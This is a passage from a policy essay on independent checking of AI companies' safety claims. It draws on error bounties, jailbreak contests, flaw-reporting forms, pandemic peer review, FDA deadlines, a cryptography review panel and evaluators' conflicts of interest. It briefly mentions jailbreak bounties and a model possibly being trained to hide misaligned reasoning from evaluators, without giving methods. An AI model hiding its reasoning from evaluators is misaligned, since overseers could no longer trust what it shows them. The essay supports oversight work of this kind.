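Arslan, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey later started a larger programme, ERROR, based at the University of Bern. It pays reviewers to check highly cited papers, mostly in psychology. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (August 2024), reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs a paper, with bonuses for errors up to a maximum of 2,500 francs. Authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

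For the first review, Russell Poldrack of Stanford University examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Poldrack checked only 10% of the studies in the paper's literature review and found minor errors that did not affect its results. Wessel's trainees then rechecked all of the studies, found more mistakes and made some new ones. Wessel calculated that they had probably still missed something. Nature reports a 96% chance that at least one error remained, while The Transmitter reports a 52% chance that Wessel and a trainee had both made the same mistake without noticing.

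ERROR has been slow. Its organisers planned 100 reviews in four years, but by July 2025, 17 months after the launch, they had published four, according to Elson's post *The ERROR project* on a statistics blog. At that pace, 100 reviews would take about 35 years. One of the four reviews found a major error that affected a paper's core conclusion.

ERROR's main obstacle is getting authors' consent, which it needs because it relies on their data and code. Authors agreed for only 17 of the first 134 papers it selected. Those authors may well be more careful than the rest, so ERROR could underestimate how common mistakes are. It also struggles to find skilled reviewers who have no ties to the authors. Many of the best candidates are young researchers who could damage their careers by criticising a senior colleague.

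But when an ERROR review finds nothing, the programme learns something, because it has paid a named expert to look. *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, lists the programme's two main goals as measuring how common errors are and estimating whether the search is worth its cost. AI companies could borrow this design. If OpenAI paid ten specialists for 200 hours each at $100 an hour, with a bonus for success, it would spend $200,000 before bonuses and know that ten capable people had really tried.

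### The sponsor's control, and the reasons for it

The company that made a safety claim usually also sets the rules for challenging it, chooses the questions and the product to be tested, judges the entries and decides what to publish. OpenAI awards money for partial wins at its own discretion. Anthropic judged that two of the four people who had answered all its questions did not have universal jailbreaks, but still paid them.

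Some of this control is hard to avoid. A biology bounty invites people to extract dangerous information, so vetting them is sensible. Anthropic considered applicants' ethical judgement as well as their experience, and it chose questions whose answers would not themselves be hazardous. There is also a security reason to keep methods that work secret, as there is for redactions in risk reports.

None of these reasons requires a company to hide the outcome. It can publish how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long the fix took without revealing any method. It might reasonably wait until the flaw is fixed, since news of a success would encourage attackers to look for it, but after that secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation.

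Sponsors could also give up some control over judging, as Gray Swan's sponsors did by letting participants appeal to the UK institute. Even judges with no stake in the result can be biased. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of 9,942 disclosed reports from software bug bounties, found that better-known reporters fared better in borderline cases. Judges could avoid this bias by assessing entries without seeing the entrants' names. The study also found that AI models tended to accept invalid reports when used as judges, so a contest with automated judging needs people to check the apparent wins as well as the appeals.

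### Reporting flaws that nobody offered a prize for

Someone who finds a flaw outside any challenge has to work out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed or which one to use. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The systems collected different details and categorised flaws differently, so anyone reporting a flaw that affected several companies had to fill in several forms.

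Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, including models from other companies. If a researcher tells only one developer about a flaw, the others may stay exposed until someone else finds and reports it. Non-disclosure agreements could make this worse, because a participant in OpenAI's programme who found that a jailbreak also worked on a rival's model might not be free to warn the rival.

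FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting form designed to solve this. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The form then produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The reporter can download it or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases of their choice at the same time. FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally.

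Sharing flaw reports more widely makes it more likely that a flaw will leak before it is repaired. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers and that smaller developers may find it harder to connect their systems. Developers also repair flaws at different speeds. It would probably be safest to send a working jailbreak to the affected developers first, and to public databases only after they have repaired the flaw.

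OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design of the flaw-reporting form, and several organisations have agreed to accept reports made with it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

A better reporting form also doesn't protect the people who use it from legal risk. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbour essential for good-faith security researchers but note that difficult questions about their liability remain. A company can promise not to sue, but that promise doesn't bind another company whose model has the same flaw, and it doesn't prevent criminal prosecution. Possessing child sexual abuse material may be a crime even when it is kept as evidence of a flaw, so FLARE-AI directs people who find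 it to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report.

Companies have some reason to be cautious about safe harbour, because a researcher's attack can look just like a criminal's in their logs. They could limit protection to researchers who register in advance, report promptly and keep any dangerous output private. Those researchers could still choose what to examine, whereas participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had permission to attack one product with five questions.

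## Expert panels and journal review at speed: COVID-19 and drug approval

In a bounty, a few specialists look for one kind of flaw. Medical journals and regulators had a bigger job in 2020. They had to judge thousands of claims about a new disease while doctors were already acting on some of them. They rearranged their procedures to work faster, and researchers later measured how much time this saved and how well the conclusions held up. In November 2026, a panel of cryptographers reviewed results from Anthropic at similar speed, and its work gives some idea of which pandemic methods would suit AI safety claims.

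### How the fast reviews worked

Authors who did not want to wait for a journal could post a preprint. Before a manuscript goes online, staff at the servers bioRxiv and medRxiv check it for plagiarism and missing parts, then a scientist or clinician checks that it is real research and unlikely to endanger the public. Screeners do not judge whether the conclusions are right. Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, counted 30,260 COVID-19 preprints on all servers by the end of October 2020, about a quarter of everything published on the disease. Despite this volume, medRxiv took on average only 0.16 days longer to screen a COVID-19 preprint than other preprints.

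Journals lose much of their time finding and waiting for referees, so some recruited them in advance. *Pandemic Publishing* (Horbach, 2020) describes a Royal Society journal that signed up 700 people who promised to review a paper within 24 to 48 hours of a request. The pool was for registered reports, in which referees assess a study's plan before anyone knows its results. *Nature* invited experts to volunteer for fast reviews, and *eLife* asked authors for fewer extra experiments and recruited younger scientists as referees.

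In June 2020, MIT Press and the University of California, Berkeley, launched *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*, a journal that reviewed other people's preprints. Traditional peer review can take four weeks or more, according to the journal's web page. The editors picked preprints that seemed important or doubtful and sent them to referees, who each wrote a review and rated the evidence as strong, reliable, potentially informative, not informative or misleading. The journal published the reviews with a link to the preprint. It did not need the authors' consent, whereas getting consent has been the main obstacle for the error-hunting programme ERROR. When a preprint in September 2020 claimed that the virus came from a laboratory, referees could publicly call it misleading without waiting for anyone to submit it to a journal.

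Drug regulators used rolling review. Normally a regulator starts its review after a company has finished its trials and submitted a complete application. In a rolling review, the company sends each batch of data as soon as it is ready, and assessors work through the early batches while the trials continue. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began reviewing the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine on 6 October 2020, starting with laboratory data. The companies applied formally at the start of December, and the agency recommended approval on 21 December. The review took 76 days, including about three weeks after the formal application. The agency saved time mostly by overlapping its work with the companies'.

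### How much faster journals became

Horbach compared 259 papers on coronaviruses that 14 journals published in the first months of 2020 with 270 earlier papers from the same journals. The average time from submission to publication fell by 49%, from 117 days to 60. Most of the reduction came from the review stage, which fell from 96 days to 51. Another 140 papers from early 2020 on other subjects took about as long as before, so the journals do not seem to have sped up their COVID-19 work by delaying other papers.

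The average hides large differences between journals.

| Journal | Days before the pandemic | Days during it |
|---|---|---|
| Eurosurveillance | 168 | 10 |
| Travel Medicine and Infectious Disease | 97 | 15 |
| Viruses | 37 | 37 |
| PLoS ONE | 257 | 209 |
| Virology | 69 | 93 |
| All 14 journals | 117 | 60 |

Some of these differences come from the sample, which includes papers on older coronaviruses. A paper published by early April 2020 after 209 days at PLoS ONE must have been submitted before the pandemic began. Such papers make the speed-up look smaller than it was for research on the new virus. But slow papers on the new virus could not have been published in time to be included, which makes the speed-up look larger. Horbach also could not separate research papers from letters and commentaries, which often only an editor reviews.

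Fraser and colleagues used ten months of data and counted from a different starting point, the day a preprint appeared online. The median time to journal publication was 68 days for COVID-19 preprints and 116 days for others. Both studies found a large reduction in time.

Kousha and Thelwall (2022), in *Covid-19 refereeing duration and impact in major medical journals*, found that major journals reviewed COVID-19 papers 1.9 to 3.4 times as fast as other papers between January and May 2020, but no faster for papers submitted in November and December. Referees can work extra hours in an emergency, but they probably can't keep doing so for years.

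*Scientific publication speed and retractions of COVID-19 pandemic original articles* reports that journals accepted 47% of COVID-19 research articles within a week and 19.5% within a day. A day is hardly enough time for an outside referee to receive, read and assess a paper unless the editor has arranged the review beforehand. The same study counted 82 retractions and withdrawals of COVID-19 articles and one for human influenza, but this is weak evidence that haste caused errors, because most of the cases involved ethical misconduct and one group of authors was responsible for 27 of them.

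### How often conclusions changed

If journal review corrects serious mistakes, conclusions should change between preprint and publication. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, examined 184 preprints that had appeared in journals by the end of April 2020. Four people compared the two versions of each abstract and graded every change in meaning. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the others. One of the 184 published papers contradicted its preprint.

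The percentages represent 15 of 87 abstracts and 7 of 97, so chance may explain part of the gap. A changed conclusion also does not necessarily mean the preprint was wrong, because the most common change was the addition of new findings, and in a fast-moving epidemic authors had more patients to report by the time of publication. Brierley and colleagues warn that they did not measure what referees contributed, because authors revise papers for other reasons too and some had received reviews before posting their preprints.

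The sample is also very selective. Only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints posted by the end of April had appeared in a journal by then, after a median wait of 19 days. The sample leaves out papers that editors rejected or held up, which are the ones most likely to contain serious errors. The study supports trust in preprints that journals publish quickly, but it provides little evidence about the other 96%.

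Later studies of treatments gave different figures because they counted different things. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021, of which 119 later appeared in journals and 33 had no journal version to compare. The outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions differed in 55% of the pairs, but the main conclusion changed in only two. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* reports a change in the abstract's conclusion for 24% of 139 studies. It counted smaller changes, included observational research and compared successive preprints as well as journal versions. Readers could mostly rely on the direction of a preprint's finding, but much less on its details.

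### Three errors that took days, weeks and months to correct

These averages show little about how long a bad claim survives. The three best-known failures of the pandemic lasted very different lengths of time.

| Claim | Published | Withdrawn | Time | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The virus contains insertions resembling HIV | Preprint, 31 January 2020 | Early February 2020 | Within 3 days | All the genetic sequences |
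| Hydroxychloroquine raises the risk of death (Surgisphere) | *The Lancet*, 22 May 2020 | 4 June 2020 | 13 days | Summary figures only |
| Ivermectin greatly reduces deaths (Elgazzar) | Preprint, 13 November 2020 | 14 July 2021 | 8 months | Summary figures; a locked data file |

The HIV preprint identified four short stretches in the virus's spike protein that resembled HIV and suggested that the resemblance was no accident. The sequences of both viruses were already in public databases, which anyone with the right training could search in a few minutes to find the same stretches in many unrelated organisms. Fraser and colleagues report that the preprint drew 129 comments on the server and was retracted within three days. They also found that it was the fourth most tweeted COVID-19 preprint of the first ten months, so the fast correction did not keep the claim from spreading.

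The *Lancet* paper had passed peer review. It described the records of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, all supplied by Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder was one of the authors. The World Health Organization paused its trial of hydroxychloroquine within days. Readers could not see the records, but they could compare the totals with public statistics. The paper reported more COVID-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking for the data. When Surgisphere refused to give the full dataset to independent auditors, the other three authors retracted the paper. The same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted an earlier paper based on Surgisphere data, 34 days after publishing it.

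The papers based on Surgisphere's records were retracted because their authors could no longer vouch for the records. In medical publishing, that is reason enough to retract, even without proof that the records are false. There is no such rule for AI companies' safety claims. When a company declines to show its evidence, the claim normally stays in the system card.

The ivermectin preprint, by Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt, lasted much longer even though a data file existed behind a paywall and a password. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, noticed copied passages, paid for the file and guessed the password, which was 1234. He and several experienced data analysts found patients who had apparently died before the study began, and blocks of patient records that nearly duplicated one another. By then, other researchers had included the trial in meta-analyses, which combine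 the results of many studies, and it accounted for much of ivermectin's apparent benefit.

The cases differed in publicity as well as access to data. The HIV and hydroxychloroquine claims were famous within hours, while few people outside the debate about ivermectin had reason to read Elgazzar's preprint closely. Still, both slower corrections depended on the underlying records. One case ended because Surgisphere refused to share them, and the other because Lawrence managed to open them. Similarly, METR found the miscount in Anthropic's staff survey after Anthropic disclosed the details behind the total.

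### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Deadlines can also speed up review, and drug regulation offers some evidence on whether they harm decisions. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on most applications within a fixed number of months. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before the deadlines.

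In one study, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). Their odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5).

The intervals are very wide because safety withdrawals are rare, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result. FDA staff challenged the study on this point in a reply in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published it. They disputed the data and reported that they did not find the same pattern in the agency's records. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn stood by their main result.

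Another objection is that deadlines may not cause the safety problems. Reviewers can approve easy drugs early, so those still waiting near the deadline may be riskier drugs that would have caused trouble after any length of review. The bunching of approvals before the deadline counts against this as a full explanation, because the law changed the timing of the FDA's decisions, not the difficulty of the drugs. A 2012 follow-up study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline with more safety problems. It also drew on FDA advisory committee records, which suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. The association is plausible and has some support, but the original figure of 5.5 is too uncertain to use as a measure of the harm done by haste.

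An outside evaluator's deadline is the AI model's launch. If the FDA misses its target or asks a company for more data, the drug stays off the market while the review continues. Apollo Research could decline to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, but the model went on sale anyway. If time pressure harms the judgement of an agency that can block a product, it probably does at least as much harm to the judgement of evaluators who cannot.

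### Cryptographers review Anthropic's results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography produced by unreleased Claude models. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about such grids seem too hard even for quantum computers. Two standards from the US agency NIST, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on that difficulty to protect data from future quantum computers. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the system efficient but may also give attackers something to exploit.

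One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits it. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks on the two standards, and even those attacks are far beyond practical reach.

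The panel had to explain why the new algorithm is a mathematical advance but no use for attacking the standards. Its running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, and this growth is much slower than cryptographers had expected. Both standards use *n* = 256. The multiple in the exponent depends on the number of blocks. Without it, the attack would take 256 to the power log₂ 256, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which large computers can manage. If it were 16, the attack would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Stronger versions add more blocks but keep *n* at 256, so they do not benefit the attack the way larger blocks would.

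Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes the general point that a formally verified proof, in which a computer has checked every step, does not establish what the result means for security. Verification settled whether the theorem was true, but the panel still had to work out whether anyone's data was in danger.

CIRG's time to first check was zero days, but several members had seen the work two weeks earlier.

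| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic sends drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government |
| By 29 November | CIRG's website promises a statement |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes; CIRG publishes its assessment |
| 1 December | The security company Trail of Bits publishes an explanation |
| 3 December | NIST publishes a statement |

Specialists with no known early access soon reached similar views. Ryan (2026) wrote for Trail of Bits, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 2 December, Valsorda (2026) called the result completely theoretical in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. This agreement matters more than the panel's speed (zero days), because it suggests Anthropic's choice of early readers did not determine the verdict.

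NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It gave no calculation, so readers have to trust its conclusion, whereas they can check CIRG's reasoning using the formula and footnotes. NIST also has a stake in the answer because the standards are its own. CIRG is not entirely disinterested either, since one of its members, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both systems, although CIRG lists its members as serving in a personal capacity. Excluding designers would probably make a panel weaker, because few people understand a system better. The risk of bias seems small because CIRG has 20 other members and its argument is public.

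The panel could not check Anthropic's statement that it had found no better classical attack (one that runs on ordinary computers) on any mainstream lattice system. Outsiders can verify that an attack works, but not how hard a company tried to find one. CIRG therefore asked AI laboratories to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. CIRG also called its assessment initial and expected others to improve the attack. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic had become somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the standards over the long run.

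### The findings nobody could check

That same week, on 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and they did not name the algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement seems to cover only the published lattice work. Soghoian understands that the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

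Other specialists had to guess. Valsorda studied which algorithms the National Security Agency told operators to abandon, and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. The internet company Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA, another common system, was affected too.

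Cryptography had the same experts and standards in both cases. The public had a reasoned assessment of the lattice results on the first day, but only inference and rumour about the undisclosed findings two days after the announcement. There may be very good reasons to withhold a working attack, but experts are of little use to the public if they cannot see the evidence or cannot talk about it.

Even the successful review had a timing problem. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) describes the panel's launch amid speculation that AI had broken widely used encryption. Many people took its website, which listed 21 eminent names and promised a statement, as confirmation. Knodel notes the irony that a group formed to calm such speculation added to it. If the panel had already existed for a year and reviewed a few routine results, its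 involvement would have alarmed far fewer people.

### What AI safety claims lack

CIRG could work quickly partly because everyone agrees on what it would mean to break ML-KEM. NIST has published the exact parameters, and cryptographers know how to count the operations an attack needs. AI companies each write and word their own thresholds. A panel asked whether a model's misalignment risk is "low" would have to spend its first days deciding what "low" means, and its members might never agree.

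A shared scale for rating evidence would be easier to adopt than a shared definition of risk. Referees for Rapid Reviews: COVID-19 rated how well the evidence supported the claim, regardless of whether they believed it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports don't include such a rating. On the journal's scale, METR might have rated the staff survey "not informative" and still agreed that the risk was very low.

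Proofs are much harder to replace. A reader can accept a formally verified theorem without trusting Anthropic, Claude or the panel. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a working jailbreak, which anyone with access can try, but it can only refute a claim. A developer's claim that its model rarely misbehaves rests on thousands of test runs, and the best the developer can offer is the raw records, which Elgazzar's critics eventually got. With transcripts and scoring code, outsiders could at least find duplicated runs, wrong totals and broken tasks. They would still have to trust that the company had not left any runs out.

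AI also has a smaller and less independent pool of experts. Most of CIRG's members work at universities, and they needed only the papers to do their work. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for companies that build them, and no company will readily show its confidential evidence to a rival's staff. METR alone wrote all five of the risk-report reviews described earlier. Volunteers could help with the public documents. If 20 referees each took ten pages of a 200-page system card, they could read all of it within the 48 hours that the Royal Society's pool promised. But frontier models now come out every few weeks, and the volunteers' goodwill might run out, as it seems to have done in medicine by the end of 2020.

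Registered reports would avoid some of that rush. Reviewers could examine a company's plan for testing a model months before the model exists, when nobody knows whether the result will suit the company. A reviewer who saw a draft of Anthropic's staff survey could have objected to its answer options before any employee filled it in.

Rolling review would save the most time before a launch, and embedded evaluators who follow a model through training already do something close to it. The EMA had an advantage over these evaluators because BioNTech and Pfizer had to send the data it asked for. The companies could not sell the vaccine in the European Union without the agency's assessment.

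## Who pays, selects and edits the evaluators

AI companies can usually launch a model without any outsider's approval, and they decide which evaluators to invite back. Evaluators who want to keep testing frontier models therefore have good reason to stay friendly with the few companies that make them, and may soften the wording of a report without noticing. The best evidence on how much it matters when companies choose their own evaluators comes from factory audits in India.

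### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

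Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors getting 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half getting 52,500.

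Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new rules cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. The factories then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme readings most severely.

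Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract customers despite the rechecks, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. They warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. Nobody has shown AI evaluators inventing results, as Gujarat's auditors did. The pressures on them come from the same sources, though they are probably weaker.

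### Fees, free credits and donors

An evaluator who depends on a company's fees may lose the next contract after an unwelcome report. They can avoid this without falsifying anything, by choosing a narrower question or describing a serious problem as a "limitation". Readers could look for this bias by comparing paid and unpaid evaluators' verdicts on the same model, but they would have to know who was paid.

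METR avoids fees but accepts free tokens from AI companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for studying AI's effect on the company's research, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for testing a company's own model seem harmless, because they only cover a cost of the test. Tokens for general engineering are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less. An evaluator that relied on free tokens for its daily work would be hurt by losing them, even if it had never accepted a fee. Publishing the tokens' value each year as a share of the evaluator's budget would reveal this dependence.

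Donations can create a similar dependence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the laboratory got 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted gifts from individuals, and Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. It received nothing from AI developers and, as of November 2026, had done no paid evaluations. Still, if those holdings were largely company shares, more than a third of its revenue depended on the value of two companies. The true share could be higher, because the policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, which leaves out former employees who still held shares.

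It is hard to predict how donations from AI companies' employees would bias an evaluator. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI's internal tests, and in 2025 it received far more from Anthropic employees than from OpenAI employees. A reader could suspect it of being too hard on OpenAI as easily as too soft. Transluce promises to disclose, with its findings, any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or employees of either, so readers can at least consider both possibilities.

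*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. The developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same few outside groups appear in different developers' cards, and some get money from developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

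These figures cover only disclosed funding and the evaluations that developers chose to cite. If a developer leaves an unwelcome outside test out of its card, the figures omit it too. Concentrated funding also makes agreement between evaluators less informative, because two groups that reach the same verdict may both be hoping for another grant from the same foundation.

### Choosing evaluators and controlling access

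An AI company can shop for a lenient evaluator, much as Gujarat's factories could shop for a lenient auditor, without asking anyone for a favourable report. It can invite a group whose methods are unlikely to find a particular problem, or not renew an arrangement with a group that found one. An evaluator who knows this may try to seem reasonable, for example by saving a complaint about missing logs for the next project. To detect shopping, outsiders would need a list of every evaluator the company approached, including those it later dropped.

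Companies have similar power over evaluators they don't pay, because they control access to their models. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. METR does most of its evaluations in partnership with developers, so a handful of companies could end much of this work by refusing access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

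A company can also influence an evaluator through the terms of access. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it could read the model's reasoning only through a connection with no guarantee that OpenAI would delete the test data. METR also based its conclusion partly on OpenAI's assurances, such as that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR listed these assurances and stated that it had not verified them. This disclosure is good practice because a conclusion that depends on a company's word is only partly independent, however honest the evaluator. Evaluators could also list the requests for evidence that the company refused.

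### Confidentiality and approval of the text

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and not judge the report's conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the same legal right to block conclusions as it later had with GPT-5.6 Sol, and an informal understanding is weak protection if a finding would embarrass the company.

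Review before publication can still protect security and trade secrets, because an evaluator may not realise that a rival could use a harmless-looking number to work out how the company trained its model. METR itself calls it very reasonable for developers to check for sensitive intellectual property. Engineers and lawyers are suited to that job, but it is less clear why communications staff needed to approve the report, since their usual job is to protect a company's reputation.

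With a launch approaching, an evaluator may feel pressure to leave out a sentence that could take three days to negotiate, long before the company objects to it. Time spent on approval reduces the few days available for testing. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected its results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

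Evaluators could make such changes visible by depositing a sealed copy of each draft with a third party before the company sees it. If anyone later questioned the report, the third party could compare it with the draft and say whether a conclusion had changed, without publishing the company's secrets. Depositing the draft would take about an hour and would not delay the report.

Some agreements keep the checker's relationship with the company confidential, as well as the company's data. Epoch AI published its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024, but did not disclose OpenAI's funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train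 on the material. The late disclosure doesn't show that the score was wrong, but for six weeks people who relied on the benchmark had no way of knowing about OpenAI's involvement.

Other agreements let a company remove evidence but not rewrite the report. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. METR says the companies then decided which non-public evidence it could disclose, but had no editorial control. These terms are better than a veto, but METR's assessment of Anthropic's research showed that a company can still remove most of the best evidence.

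### Jobs, friends and shared beliefs

Few people understand frontier models, so evaluation organizations and AI companies try to hire the same ones. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company may want to impress its staff, and one who used to work there may find it hard to believe that former colleagues made a serious mistake. Dated job histories would reveal most of these ties. Discussions about a future job are harder to detect because only the evaluator and the company know about them.

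Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one of the evaluators in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, includes a question about whether any evaluator simultaneously works for the company or a direct competitor. METR could correctly answer no, so readers learned of the talks only because METR disclosed more in its assessment than that question required.

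Bak-Coleman found similar gaps elsewhere. Someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this. A former OpenAI consultant who had contributed to GPT-4o's system card later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. Neither case shows that anyone distorted a finding. But the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily include the same question.

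AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly forbid a rival from doing so. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now working inside OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, whose work at OpenAI is in any case mostly technical help. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, they let experts with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Evaluators could likewise let a colleague with ties to a rival company explain a method but not write the verdict.

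Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would probably disqualify some METR staff under the rules for financial auditors. An evaluator may dread accusing a friend of carelessness, and readers will rarely know about the conflict of interest unless the evaluator discloses it.

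Shared beliefs can influence evaluators who have no personal ties to a company. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how money and staff from that movement connect many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members. For example, one METR board member was also a founding adviser at Transluce.

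This criticism is fair, but it doesn't imply that evaluators will be lenient. People who joined the field because they fear an AI catastrophe are at least as likely to exaggerate a danger as to play it down. A shared outlook probably affects which questions they ask more than how leniently they judge the answers. Brundage and colleagues found that outside tests using non-public information concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception, and they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most. Comparing the topics of outside tests with the incidents users report would show what evaluators had overlooked.

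### Evidence of independence

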